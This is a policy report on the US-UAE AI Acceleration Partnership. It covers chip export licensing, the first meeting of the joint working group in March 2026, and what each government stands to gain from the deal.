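# The first US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership working group meeting, March 2026

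## The 2025 agreement and the rules on exporting AI chips

Officials from the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) gathered in Washington on 26 March 2026 for the first interagency meeting of a joint working group on artificial intelligence. The two governments had promised to set up the group when they announced the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership in May 2025. The partnership is a framework for building very large data centres in Abu Dhabi and protecting the American technology inside them.

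Most of that technology consists of chips. AI companies train and run their models on specialised processors, using tens or hundreds of thousands at a time for the largest systems. The most sought-after ones come from the US company Nvidia. The UAE has the land and capital to house them, but it cannot buy the best ones without the US government's permission, and much of the partnership depends on how and when the government grants it.

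### Why the UAE needs US permission

An export licence is the US government's permission to send a controlled item to a particular recipient abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules on which items need a licence, and decides on applications. Its powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and cover exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers between parties inside a foreign country. A data centre operator in Abu Dhabi that has lawfully received controlled chips is therefore still subject to US rules if it later wants to sell them to a neighbour.

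BIS can also attach conditions to a licence. In September 2024 the US government approved the export of advanced AI chips to a facility in the UAE that Microsoft would operate, but restricted both access to the chips and how they could be used, as Chavez recounts in *U.S. AI Statecraft* (2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on what it is and where it is going. BIS sorts countries into groups, and *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the Federal Register notice of the July 2026 rule that eased the controls, describes how the UAE was classified before then. The UAE was in Group B, which made it eligible for some licence exceptions, or standing permissions to ship without an individual licence. It was also in Groups D:3 and D:4, which concern chemical and biological weapons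 and missile technology, and this ruled out other exceptions. For example, an American manufacturer could not use the exception for temporary exports to display a drone subject to missile technology controls at a defence fair in the UAE.

US regulations require a licence to send the most powerful AI chips anywhere in the world. Since May 2025, however, BIS has enforced that requirement only for destinations in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that are not also in the more favoured Groups A:5 or A:6, and for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. BIS enforced the requirement in full for the UAE because the country was in D:4, the missile group, and in neither of the favoured groups. A second, less powerful grade of AI chip also needed a licence there.

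The Biden administration issued a more elaborate scheme, the AI diffusion rule, in its last days in office in January 2025. The rule divided the world into three tiers: countries with unlimited access to American AI chips, countries with capped access, and countries such as China and Russia with none. The Gulf states were in the middle tier, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a Reuters report. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, which removed the caps but left the licence requirement in place. BIS guidance issued that week meant the chip deals President Trump was announcing on his tour of the Gulf still needed the Commerce Department's approval, according to Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025).

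As an alternative to case-by-case licensing, BIS can approve a foreign data centre operator in advance under its Data Center Validated End-User programme, if the operator accepts audits and reporting. As of October 2025, Chavez had found no sign that any Gulf company had obtained this status. Chips for the UAE therefore depended on individual licences, which a framework between the two governments could make more likely but could not replace.

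### What the two governments published in May 2025

The U.S. Department of Commerce and the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs each published the partnership's public text, under the title *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*. The two versions are identical and four paragraphs long, and the Emirati one is dated 16 May 2025. The words "chip" and "licence" do not appear in the text. President Biden and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, had already concluded an agreement on AI cooperation in September 2024, according to *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

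The opening paragraph establishes the partnership to deepen cooperation on "critical technologies" and to protect them, based on "a set of joint commitments". The governments did not list the commitments.

The United States committed to helping launch a 1-gigawatt AI data centre, the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, to serve regional demand for computing. (The industry measures data centres by electrical power because power limits how many chips a site can run. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) The project has to meet "robust US security standards", but the governments did not name these either.

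The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), a longer announcement on 15 May, gave some details of the physical plan. The site, the UAE-US AI Campus, is to cover ten square miles and draw on nuclear, solar and gas power. G42 will build it, and several US companies will help to operate it. The two governments reserved its computing power for US "hyperscalers", meaning the largest cloud companies, and for approved cloud providers. They also promised to work together on stricter checks of customers' identities. The first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, a cluster that G42 is developing with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025), the UAE's ambassador in Washington gave an early target of 200 megawatts in 2026.

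G42 is a state-backed AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Chavez judges that the UAE effectively controls it. By April 2024, G42 had begun removing its Chinese hardware under US pressure. That month, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board, in a deal that came with a binding security agreement between the two companies. G42's subsidiaries include Khazna, which builds data centres, and Core42, which runs its cloud and infrastructure business.

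Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a brother of the UAE's president, chairs G42. He is also the country's national security adviser and chairs its Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council. He therefore holds senior roles in both the company that is to build the campus and the government that has promised to guard the technology in it.

The framework's third subject is Emirati investment in the United States. The two governments agreed to make it more efficient for "UAE Investment Funds" to invest there, as part of an Emirati programme of investment in American digital infrastructure. Any such change would chiefly concern the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the text does not mention. CFIUS, chaired by the Treasury, brings together several US departments to screen foreign investments for security risks. It can clear a deal, demand changes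 to it or refer it to the president, who can block it. Emirati investors know the process well. CFIUS cleared G42's investment in the American chip designer Cerebras on 31 March 2025, and on 8 May the Treasury announced a "Known Investor" pilot to speed up reviews. The UAE had long lobbied for such a measure, according to the Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan report that is hostile to the deal but useful for its dates.

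In the last part of the agreement, the governments gave themselves 30 days, until mid-June 2025, to establish the working group, and described its job as "to implement, monitor and assess progress on the above". They did not specify which agencies would belong to it, how often it would meet, whether it could compel anyone to hand over information, or whether it would report to the public.

### What remains unpublished

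Neither government appears to have published a fuller text, but there are good reasons to think they agreed to more than the four paragraphs contain. The public text refers to "the agreement" and "joint commitments" as existing elsewhere. *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), a White House fact sheet from the same visit, described a signed AI agreement with two terms that the published framework lacks. The UAE committed to invest in, build or finance US data centres "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE", and to align its national security regulations more closely with American ones, with protections against diversion (the passing of controlled technology to people or countries not allowed to have it). In the U.S. Department of Commerce announcement, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, also mentioned "strong security guarantees"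 without saying what they were.

Officials have referred to an "AI agreement", a framework on "advanced technology cooperation" and, in the Federal Register notice of July 2026, an "Artificial Intelligence Cooperation framework". Outsiders cannot be sure whether these are one document or several.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments*, the Case-Zablocki Act, as amended in 2022, requires the secretary of state to send Congress the text of international agreements and certain non-binding instruments, along with the legal authority for each, and requires the State Department to publish much of this on its website. Whether the act covers the May 2025 deal depends on the deal's exact form, which is not public. The duty to publish is narrower than the duty to report, so Congress may have a text that the public does not.

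There may also have been no finished text to publish in May 2025. Five people briefed on the campus project said soon afterwards that US officials had not yet settled the security conditions for exporting the chips or how to enforce the agreement, The New Arab reported. In October, Chavez described both as still unresolved. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) had thought that many specifics of the Gulf deals in general would probably never be disclosed, and that the governments might leave some of them to be decided during implementation.

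Without the text, several basic facts remain unconfirmed, including the number of chips. Unnamed sources gave Reuters the most often repeated figure, up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, and said a fifth would go to G42 and the rest to US companies. KSL noted that the White House and Commerce Department statements of May 2025 did not mention wider access to chips. No one outside the two governments knows whether the United States committed to granting licences or only to considering them favourably.

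The terms of the matching investment are equally unclear. "As large and as powerful" could refer to electrical capacity, the number of chips or money spent, and the White House gave no deadline for building the American data centres. It is also unclear who would run the Abu Dhabi site. Lutnick said that American companies would operate the data centres. According to the announcement that included his statement, US companies would operate the campus "in partnership" with G42, while Chavez expected G42 to run the buildings and US firms to run the AI systems inside them. These accounts may be compatible, but the difference matters a good deal for determining who could stop misuse of the chips.

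This limits what observers can conclude about compliance. They can check whether the working group met, whether BIS issued licences and whether buildings went up, but they cannot compare these events with the actual commitments or know what would happen if one side broke them.

### From the announcement to the first meeting

During those ten months the UAE also joined Pax Silica, a second American initiative that is easily confused with the partnership. Pax Silica is a US-led group of countries, run from the State Department, that aims to secure the supply chains on which AI depends, from minerals and energy to semiconductors. The UAE signed up in January 2026. The group has a wider industrial purpose than the partnership, which is bilateral and concerns data centres, technology protection and investment. Its investor consortium includes the Abu Dhabi fund Mubadala, SoftBank and Singapore's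 Temasek. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, has spoken publicly for both initiatives. In November 2026 the UAE also joined the United States and eight other countries in a declaration on safeguarding sensitive AI technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*).

The main steps between the agreement and the meeting were these:

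- 13 May 2025: The Commerce Department announces the end of the AI diffusion rule and its caps on chips for the Gulf.
- 15 May 2025: President Trump and Sheikh Mohamed attend the unveiling of the campus in Abu Dhabi, and the Commerce Department announces the framework.
- 28 May 2025: Al Otaiba states that approved Emirati organisations will hold US chips under a "Regulated Technology Environment", a set of security rules with audits and oversight by both governments.
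- Mid-June 2025: The 30 days for establishing the working group run out.
- 24 July 2025: The National (2025) quotes Al Otaiba as saying that teams from both sides are still working "to get chips moving".
- October 2025: News emerges that BIS has issued licences for Nvidia chips under the May agreement, after the UAE made concrete plans for reciprocal investment, according to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025). The licences cover only American companies operating in the UAE, such as Oracle, and leave out G42, as Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* explained.
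- 19 November 2025: The Commerce Department authorises chip exports to G42 itself.
- January 2026: The UAE joins Pax Silica.
- 23 March 2026: Helberg announces that an Emirati delegation will come to Washington that Thursday and points out that the 2025 partnership had called for an AI working group, The National (2026) reported. The UAE has by then been under Iranian missile and drone attack for several weeks.
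- 26 March 2026: The working group holds its first interagency meeting.

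## What happened at the meeting of 26 March 2026

Almost everything publicly known about the discussion comes from a note the State Department published on 6 April, eleven days after the meeting. Reporters received it by email, and UAE Preferred, an Emirati promotional site, reprinted it. The note is the US government's summary of what officials from both sides said, not a text that both sides signed.

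### Who attended

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, chaired the meeting with Mohamed Al Suwaidi, the UAE's minister of investment. The American side included senior people from the Departments of State, Commerce, Energy, Treasury and War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), and from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement*, a trade newsletter article written with the help of AI. The National's *US-UAE AI working group's first meeting 'deepens alignment'* reported that other Emirati officials and company leaders joined in person or remotely. Neither outlet named the companies. G42's executives were probably there, since the company came up throughout the discussion, but it is unclear whether any American chip or cloud company took part.

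Helberg could speak for US policy but could not grant export licences, because BIS, part of the Commerce Department, issues them. The Treasury had reason to attend because it chairs CFIUS, the committee that screens Emirati investments. Al Suwaidi's portfolio covers the UAE's investment pledges more directly than its security commitments.

The meeting also had a diplomatic purpose. Helberg announced it three days beforehand, while Iran was attacking the UAE. He told The National that American officials would "reaffirm how much we value our bilateral relationship" and praised the Emiratis' courage. He and Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state, were due to host an Eid dinner at the State Department for the delegation and Gulf ambassadors on the day of the meeting.

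Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House of Representatives, gave a guest presentation. He told the officials that Congress highly valued the partnership, which he called "strategic for both nations". He also stressed that the United States needs trusted partners to keep its lead in AI and compete with China.

The speaker has no formal role in a meeting of executive agencies, but the Emiratis had reason to want reassurance about Congress. In June 2025, people briefed on the campus project described opposition to it in both parties over the UAE's ties with China, The New Arab reported. A speaker has considerable influence over which bills reach the House floor, so Johnson's support is useful to the Emiratis, but it does not bind other members, and he does not control the Senate.

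### How firm the commitments were

US officials called their commitments under the 2025 agreement "ironclad", including "continued UAE access to U.S.-origin AI chips, with demonstrable security compliance", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

The State Department now openly counted wider access to chips among US promises. As KSL noted, the official statements of May 2025 had not mentioned it.

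The security condition makes the promise much weaker than "ironclad" suggests. The State Department did not explain who would judge compliance, what evidence would be enough, or what would happen to chips already in Abu Dhabi if the UAE fell short. It also did not say how many chips "continued access" meant, so BIS could keep the promise with a few thousand chips or several hundred thousand. In March 2026 the chips still needed export licences, and the government could have refused one on security grounds without breaking the promise.

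Middle East AI News reported that officials discussed the export controls, investment screening and protection measures "needed to unlock advanced AI chip exports to the UAE". The exports therefore still had to be unlocked, which makes it odd to call the commitment ironclad. The American side probably considered its promise firm but the Emirati safeguards unfinished.

The Emirati commitments were less firm. UAE officials said they wanted to continue the partnership and intended to "deepen alignment with US technology and standards", but they reserved the UAE's right to make sovereign decisions. By "alignment" they meant that the UAE would use American technology and adopt American rules for protecting it, not the term's usual sense in AI research of getting an AI system to do what its developers or users intend.

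Middle East AI News gave one example of those standards, NIST SP 800-53. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes this catalogue of security controls for information systems, which covers matters such as who can log in and what records an operator must keep. The National did not report this detail, and the newsletter is a weak source for it. But US federal agencies use the catalogue widely, and it would be a natural choice for a data centre that has to satisfy American inspectors.

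The stated intention does not bind the UAE, and the reservation about sovereignty lets it decide how far to align. This matters most for its dealings with China. The New Arab reported that Huawei and Alibaba Cloud were still active in the UAE in mid-2025. The quoted wording would not require the government to remove them.

Emirati officials have since made bolder statements. In July 2026, after the United States had eased its export controls, the UAE's commercial attaché in Washington, Jawaher AlMheiri, told a business lunch that the country was "all in on American AI" and "not hedging", according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.A.E. Commercial Attaché Discusses A:5 Designation*. Her remarks are good evidence of how the UAE wants Washington to see it, but they do not change the terms of the agreement.

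The UAE reaffirmed its pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States but added no new sum or schedule.

The State Department wrote that both sides regarded G42's security rules, the Regulated Technology Environment, as "a gold-standard framework for managing sensitive technologies". The department said the system was already operating, but that G42 was working to improve it "in line with jointly agreed security and governance requirements". The terms were still open in mid-2025, but the two governments had evidently agreed on at least some security requirements for G42 since then. The department did not list them.

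The department was more cautious about the common operating picture, the proposed system for letting US partners see how G42 uses the chips. In February, Helberg had testified to Congress that G42 "agreed to build" it and that it could give American policymakers "total transparency and assurance" about access to G42's clusters, according to The National (2026). According to the April note, G42 and its US partners were only "exploring" it. Both statements can be true, since a company may agree to build something before settling on a design. But "exploring" the system does not commit the companies to building a working version or to a date for one.

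The two sides agreed to "deepen technical exchanges on the implementation of export control and investment screening regulations", including on G42's monitoring plans. They also agreed to discuss ways to make licensing more predictable and to arrange follow-up talks among officials below the rank of the chairs. These were all commitments to further talks, and the note contained no new instructions for BIS licensing officers on handling applications from Abu Dhabi.

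The two governments' September 2024 joint statement on AI had also listed "efficient licensing for AI infrastructure" among its goals, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE, US governments issue joint statement on artificial intelligence*. A year and a half later, under a different US president, officials were still looking for ways to make licensing more predictable.

### What the State Department left out

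The State Department did not say how many chips the UAE would receive, although there was a precedent for publishing a figure, since the licence approvals of November 2025 had come with a public ceiling on what G42 could buy. It set no deadlines for licences, the monitoring system or the improvements to G42's security rules. It announced no signed text and no date for a second meeting.

The note also did not mention testing AI models for safety. In the note, security means keeping chips and other sensitive technology away from people who should not have them. It does not cover what models trained or run on those chips might be able to do, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack, or who should check them before release. Besides licensing and investment, the 2024 joint statement included ethical AI research, cybersecurity, training for researchers and policymakers, clean energy and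 help for developing countries. Only a fairly narrow part of that programme reappears in the account of the March meeting, mostly the trade in chips and capital.

Some of the gaps are normal for a diplomatic summary, and the officials may have discussed numbers and dates in private. The missing date for another meeting is harder to explain, because a group meant to monitor progress needs to meet more than once.

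### How the accounts compare

Press reports of the meeting differ mainly in emphasis because the reporters all worked from the same note. Bloomberg Government, which writes for people who follow federal regulation, led with the talks on export controls and investment screening. The National put "deepens alignment" in its headline and quoted the praise of G42 at length.

A few of the differences affect the meaning. The National reported that the agreements on chips remained "ironclad" but left out the condition about security compliance, so readers could easily have taken the American promise as unconditional. The Pakistani outlet Geo News kept the condition in *US, UAE deepen AI partnership despite regional tensions*. UAE Preferred's headline used "ironclad" for the partnership as a whole, although the US officials had used it for their own commitments. The use of "gold standard" has also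 broadened. The State Department applied the phrase to one company's compliance system, while the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* uses it as a heading for cooperation between the two countries.

Middle East AI News added background to its report, including the unconfirmed figure of 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, which it did not attribute to the meeting.

None of these reports quotes a participant describing what happened at the meeting, so their agreement does little to corroborate the American version. They also do not say what the Emiratis asked for and failed to get, or whether the US departments disagreed among themselves.

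### A meeting nine months overdue

The framework published by the U.S. Department of Commerce gave the governments 30 days to establish the working group. Counting from the department's announcement on 15 May 2025, the deadline fell on 14 June. The first interagency meeting took place 315 days after the announcement and 285 days after the deadline. (Counting from 16 May, the date on the Emirati copy, takes one day off each of the last two figures.)

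The governments had promised to establish the group within 30 days, but not to convene it in that time. They could have chosen its members by mid-June and begun with smaller talks, which is consistent with the State Department's phrase "first interagency meeting". Teams from the two countries were in contact by July 2025, as The National reported. But there is no public record of either government announcing the group's existence, or of a session under its name before March 2026. Officials were probably negotiating throughout this period without a formal joint body.

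The March meeting is easily confused with an earlier, similarly named industry event. On 15 October 2025, the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council, a business association, held a session of its "Tech Working Group" on the partnership alongside the GITEX technology fair. More than 100 executives and officials attended, and the panel included speakers from G42, Microsoft, Cisco and AMD. Representatives of both governments took part, but the forum had no authority to implement or monitor an agreement between states.

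The council's summary of that session, *Business Council Tech Meeting Breaks New Ground* (2025), described progress on the two governments' commitments as tied to chip approvals that were "still awaited", so a group meant to assess progress would have had little to review at that point.

Neither government has publicly explained the delay. Two likely causes are the unsettled security terms of mid-2025 and disputes inside the Trump administration. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, an analysis critical of the later easing of controls, blames "bureaucratic infighting" for repeated delays to chip exports. Both explanations are about the chips, so applying them to the working group involves some guesswork.

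G42 and some American companies in the UAE had received licence approvals by November 2025, so the group evidently did not have to meet before licences could be granted. The war may have finally prompted the meeting. Asked about the group in March, Helberg said its work was "even more meaningful" in light of current events.

### Has the group met again?

There is no public evidence that the working group held a second interagency meeting between March and early December 2026. Emirati and American officials met often in those months, sometimes to discuss the same subjects, but the published accounts do not describe those talks as working group meetings.

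In May, Omran Sharaf, the UAE's assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, led a delegation to Washington. He spoke at the AI Expo, an industry event, and met Helberg, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios and US chief technology officer Ethan Klein. *H.E. Omran Sharaf Meets Officials from U.S. Department of State* (UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes the visit but does not mention the working group.

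A meeting the following month was closer to the group's job of assessing progress. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who chairs the UAE's Executive Affairs Authority, met the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to review a year of investment. They also discussed the AI partnership and went through a progress report on the UAE's investment targets, according to the UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Deepen Investment in Key Sectors, Building on Foundational Partnership* (2026). Al Mubarak also saw Helberg and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on the trip. But he and Lutnick met as the officials their governments had appointed in May 2025 to start a separate economic framework. Some of the work of assessing progress, at least on investment, seems to have been done through that framework.

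Two other forms of contact are also separate from the working group. A summit of Pax Silica, the US-led supply chain initiative, gave the two sides another occasion to meet, as the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes in *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit*. In July the two countries launched Task Force Talon Synapse to work on military uses of AI, as Combs (2026) reports in *UAE and US to develop AI military applications*.

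Sharaf returned to Washington around the start of October with the head of the UAE's Cyber Security Council and representatives of its space agency. He met Kratsios and Helberg again. At the Commerce Department he discussed export administration and how to build on the recent US decision to move the UAE into the favoured Group A:5. These subjects overlap heavily with the March agenda, but Al Bayan's *وفد إماراتي يعزز التعاون التكنولوجي مع الولايات المتحدة* (2026), an Arabic report from the Emirati state news agency, describes a series of separate appointments and does not mention the working group or Al Suwaidi.

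Lower-ranking officials may well have held the technical exchanges promised in March, since governments seldom announce such talks. A second full meeting would probably have been publicised, because Helberg announced the first in advance and the State Department publicised it afterwards as proof of the importance both governments attached to the partnership.

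## Why the two governments want the partnership

### The American case

US officials defend the partnership mainly as part of a contest with China. Helberg told a congressional committee that the defining question was "who will control the industrial foundations that make AI possible", and who would have to depend on the winners, according to New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*. Decode39's *Undersecretary Helberg explains Pax Silica and the Indo-Pacific AI play* describes a press briefing on Pax Silica at which he presented computing power, silicon, critical minerals and energy as strategic assets for allies to share.

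The argument for selling to the Gulf rests on how countries buy AI. They need a complete "stack" of chips, data centres, cloud software and models, which only the United States and China can supply. Buyers tend to stay with their first supplier because their engineers learn that supplier's tools and would have to rewrite much of their software for another company's chips. On this view, if Washington refuses to sell, the buyers will turn to Huawei and Alibaba, and China will gain the revenue and the influence. Lutnick similarly presented the May 2025 deal as a way to extend American technology to a strategic partner in the region.

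Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, sees Abu Dhabi as a valuable distributor of American AI as well as a customer for it. In a July 2025 article for Foreign Policy, which the UAE Embassy quotes, he wrote that Gulf data centres would be commercially and technically aligned with American firms and would act as a "force multiplier for US AI capacity". He argued that they could outdo China's efforts to spread its own AI stack through the Middle East, Africa and South Asia.

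Supporters also point to Gulf money and energy. Brett McGurk, a former Middle East coordinator at the US National Security Council, argued in August 2025 that the United States needs the Gulf states to stay ahead in AI, because they have money and energy to offer and will put matching sums into American infrastructure. (McGurk now advises Cisco, one of the companies behind Stargate UAE.)

Whether Gulf data centres add to American capacity depends on what is scarce. If US companies have chips waiting for electricity, a site in Abu Dhabi with its own power supply lets them run those chips. If the chips themselves are short, each one installed in Abu Dhabi is one fewer in Texas or Virginia. The Emirati promise to build or finance equally large data centres in the United States partly addresses this concern. Core42, for example, is tripling its American data centre capacity, according to *Pax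 Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships Turning AI Ambition into Reality* (AlMheiri, 2026). But the new American data centres will need chips too, so matching investment would not ease a chip shortage.

Washington also wants the partnership because conditional supply gives it influence. A buyer who needs a licence for each shipment has good reason to do what the licensing government asks. This has worked before. G42 began removing its Chinese hardware under US pressure, and BIS issued the first licences under the May 2025 agreement after the UAE had made concrete plans for reciprocal investment. The influence is strongest before delivery. Once chips are running in Abu Dhabi, the United States can still withhold later generations and technical support, but it cannot easily take the chips back. Easing the controls, as BIS did in July 2026, also reduces this influence.

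This argument is in tension with the warning about China. A threat to withhold chips works best on a buyer with no other supplier. If Huawei could readily supply Abu Dhabi, the United States would have a strong reason to sell but little power to set terms. Otherwise, the United States could set demanding terms and take its time. So both arguments depend a good deal on how many chips China could actually have sold.

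### Would China supply the Gulf instead?

In 2025 China almost certainly could not have supplied AI chips on the scale the UAE wanted. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that June that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, could produce at most 200,000 of them that year and would deliver most or all of them inside China. Bloomberg reported a month later that Huawei had offered an older model, the Ascend 910B, to potential customers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but only in the low thousands. The UAE was meanwhile in talks for up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, according to an unconfirmed Reuters figure.

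In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to expand production and make about 600,000 of its leading AI chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. The research firm SemiAnalysis had estimated that one 910C has about a third of the computing power of one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation then on offer to the Gulf. At that ratio, replacing 500,000 Nvidia chips would take about 1.5 million Ascends, two and a half times Huawei's planned output for 2026. It would also leave none for Chinese customers, who were themselves short of chips.

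The Huawei figure is a production plan and may differ from what the company made or exported in 2026. Kessler runs the agency responsible for holding Chinese chipmakers back, so he had some interest in a low estimate. The gap is also smaller for G42 alone, whose reported fifth of the supply, 100,000 Nvidia chips, would equal about 300,000 Ascends, or half of Huawei's planned output. Beijing could have chosen to ship a smaller number for a showcase project in the Gulf, even if that left Chinese companies with fewer chips, but such a project would be far smaller than a 5-gigawatt campus.

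The claim is more persuasive as a forecast. If the United States had refused to sell for several years while Chinese production grew, Gulf buyers might well have acquired Chinese systems and the skills to run them. That is a stronger reason to keep the UAE as a long-term customer than to approve any particular shipment quickly.

A country also need not choose between the American and Chinese stacks, because it can combine layers from both. In September 2025, G42 and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think, a model for step-by-step reasoning. They built it on Qwen 2.5, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba lets anyone download, and ran it on chips from the American company Cerebras. Selling American chips to Abu Dhabi did not keep Chinese AI out of the data centre, but it did mean that the hardware, the part Washington can control through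 licences, was American.

### The Emirati case

The UAE's most immediate interest is a reliable supply of the best chips. Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that Abu Dhabi and his company had spent over two years building a record as "a reliable and trusted partner" to American companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia. G42 built that record partly by giving up its Chinese suppliers, which made it more vulnerable if the United States refused it chips.

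The UAE government also plans to use the computing power itself. AlMheiri wrote in July 2026 that Sheikh Mohamed, the UAE's president, wants half of federal government operations to run within two years on agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. A state that depends on AI that much has to worry about a foreign government cutting off its supply.

Ambassador Al Otaiba made the economic case in a speech in Washington on 8 May 2026 (UAE Embassy, *Ambassador Al Otaiba Delivers Remarks at SCSP AI+ Expo*, 2026). He compared joining Pax Silica with the UAE's departure from OPEC, the group of oil-exporting states, after nearly 60 years. He argued that OPEC was for countries that depend on oil, whereas energy now accounts for less than a quarter of the UAE's GDP. He said "the new club" is built on AI, advanced technology and trusted partnerships.

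The GDP figure probably makes the change look more complete than it is, because it does not show how much of the state's revenue comes from oil, or how much of the capital in its investment funds originally did. Those funds are paying for a good part of the AI programme. Data centres also let the country use its plentiful energy to sell computing instead of exporting the fuel.

The third Emirati aim is to export AI services. Al Otaiba said that American technology in Abu Dhabi could serve roughly half the world's population. The Commerce Department had made a similar claim in May 2025, counting the people who live within 3,200 kilometres. Distance matters because data takes time to travel, although a round trip over 3,200 kilometres of optical fibre takes only about three hundredths of a second. A voice assistant or a factory control system might need a delay that short, but a chatbot takes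 much longer than that to write an answer, so it could serve the same users from further away. The stronger commercial argument is probably that many nearby countries have few large data centres of their own.

If US companies receive four-fifths of the chips, as Reuters' sources said, they will sell most of the services, and the Emirati side will earn money mainly from buildings and power. G42 has pressed hard for its own licences because a share of the chips would let it sell AI services under its own name.

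Emirati officials also want a closer security tie. A 1994 defence cooperation agreement allows the United States to store military equipment in the UAE, according to the UAE Embassy's *UAE and US Defense Systems Cooperation*. President Biden named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in 2024. Nearly 5,000 US service members are stationed there, but the two countries have no formal treaty alliance, according to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military forms first bilateral AI task force with United Arab Emirates* (2026). An American president therefore has no treaty duty to defend the UAE, but billions of dollars' worth of American computers in the country would give any president another reason to do so.

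The war with Iran has given that reasoning mixed support. The UAE fought alongside the United States and Israel, intercepted thousands of Iranian projectiles and took part in strikes on Iran's weapons, DefenseScoop reported. Iran hit back at Emirati infrastructure and at US data processing facilities in the country. American data centres evidently did not deter those attacks, and they put more American targets within Iran's reach. In his May speech, Al Otaiba said the UAE was reviewing its data centres and energy facilities and would "harden what needs hardening".

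The war also seems to have helped the UAE get chips. According to the UAE Embassy, BIS explained the July easing by pointing to the country's rank as a Major Defense Partner and to the help it had given American security. DefenseScoop described the change as a reported reward for Emirati help in the war. At the March meeting, US officials had tied access to "demonstrable security compliance", but military help does not prove that nobody is misusing the chips.

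### How far "not hedging" goes

In the same speech, Al Otaiba said, "We are not hedging. We are not diversifying away." According to the State Department's account of the March meeting six weeks earlier, Emirati officials had reserved the UAE's right to make sovereign decisions.

The two statements are compatible. A sovereign state can choose to rely on one supplier, and Al Otaiba described the decision that way: "We made a choice." He was speaking about American technology, and he did not promise to reduce trade with China, turn down Chinese investment or take Washington's side in other disputes.

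The two governments would come into conflict if Washington asked for something the UAE did not want to give, such as removing Huawei from its phone networks, barring Chinese companies from Emirati cloud services that use no American chips, or changing the ownership of G42. The UAE could refuse any of these requests and still say, fairly enough, that its AI clusters were American.

The UAE has made a firmer commitment before. In its 2009 nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, it gave up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel on its territory, both of which can produce material for a bomb. Arms control specialists came to call the arrangement the "gold standard". The UAE Embassy now cites the agreement as evidence that the country can look after sensitive technology, and uses the same phrase for cooperation on AI. But the nuclear limits were specific, published and legally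 binding, and nothing published about the AI partnership contains a comparable limit.

The claim that the UAE is "not hedging" is therefore credible for the most advanced chips, where the UAE would lose a great deal by turning to Huawei. It is much less credible for phone networks, trade or diplomacy, where China has more to offer and the UAE has promised less.

### What alignment has meant since March

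The UAE has joined three more American initiatives since the working group met, each on a different subject. None is known to have imposed a binding obligation on the country.

When the UAE joined Pax Silica, it signed the group's founding declaration, which is non-binding according to *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain* (Ng, 2025). Saeed Al Hajeri, a minister of state, led the Emirati delegation to the group's second summit, held in Washington in June 2026. According to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the delegation included G42, Core42, the AI investment company MGX and the national telecoms regulator.

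The UAE signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity there, along with more than thirty other countries. By AlMheiri's summary, the signatories recommitted to policies that favour innovation, private research and development, and resilient supply chains. Almost any government could sign this without changing its policies. Helberg promoted the statement as a pro-growth approach to AI rather than a restrictive one, according to IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026).

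The United States made the more concrete announcements, including $50 million in foreign assistance; the Foundry School, a training programme with Stanford University; and Pax Pass, a platform for moving valuable AI supply chain products between countries. Al Hajeri said the UAE would support Pax Silica through investments and shared projects, but the ministry did not specify amounts or projects.

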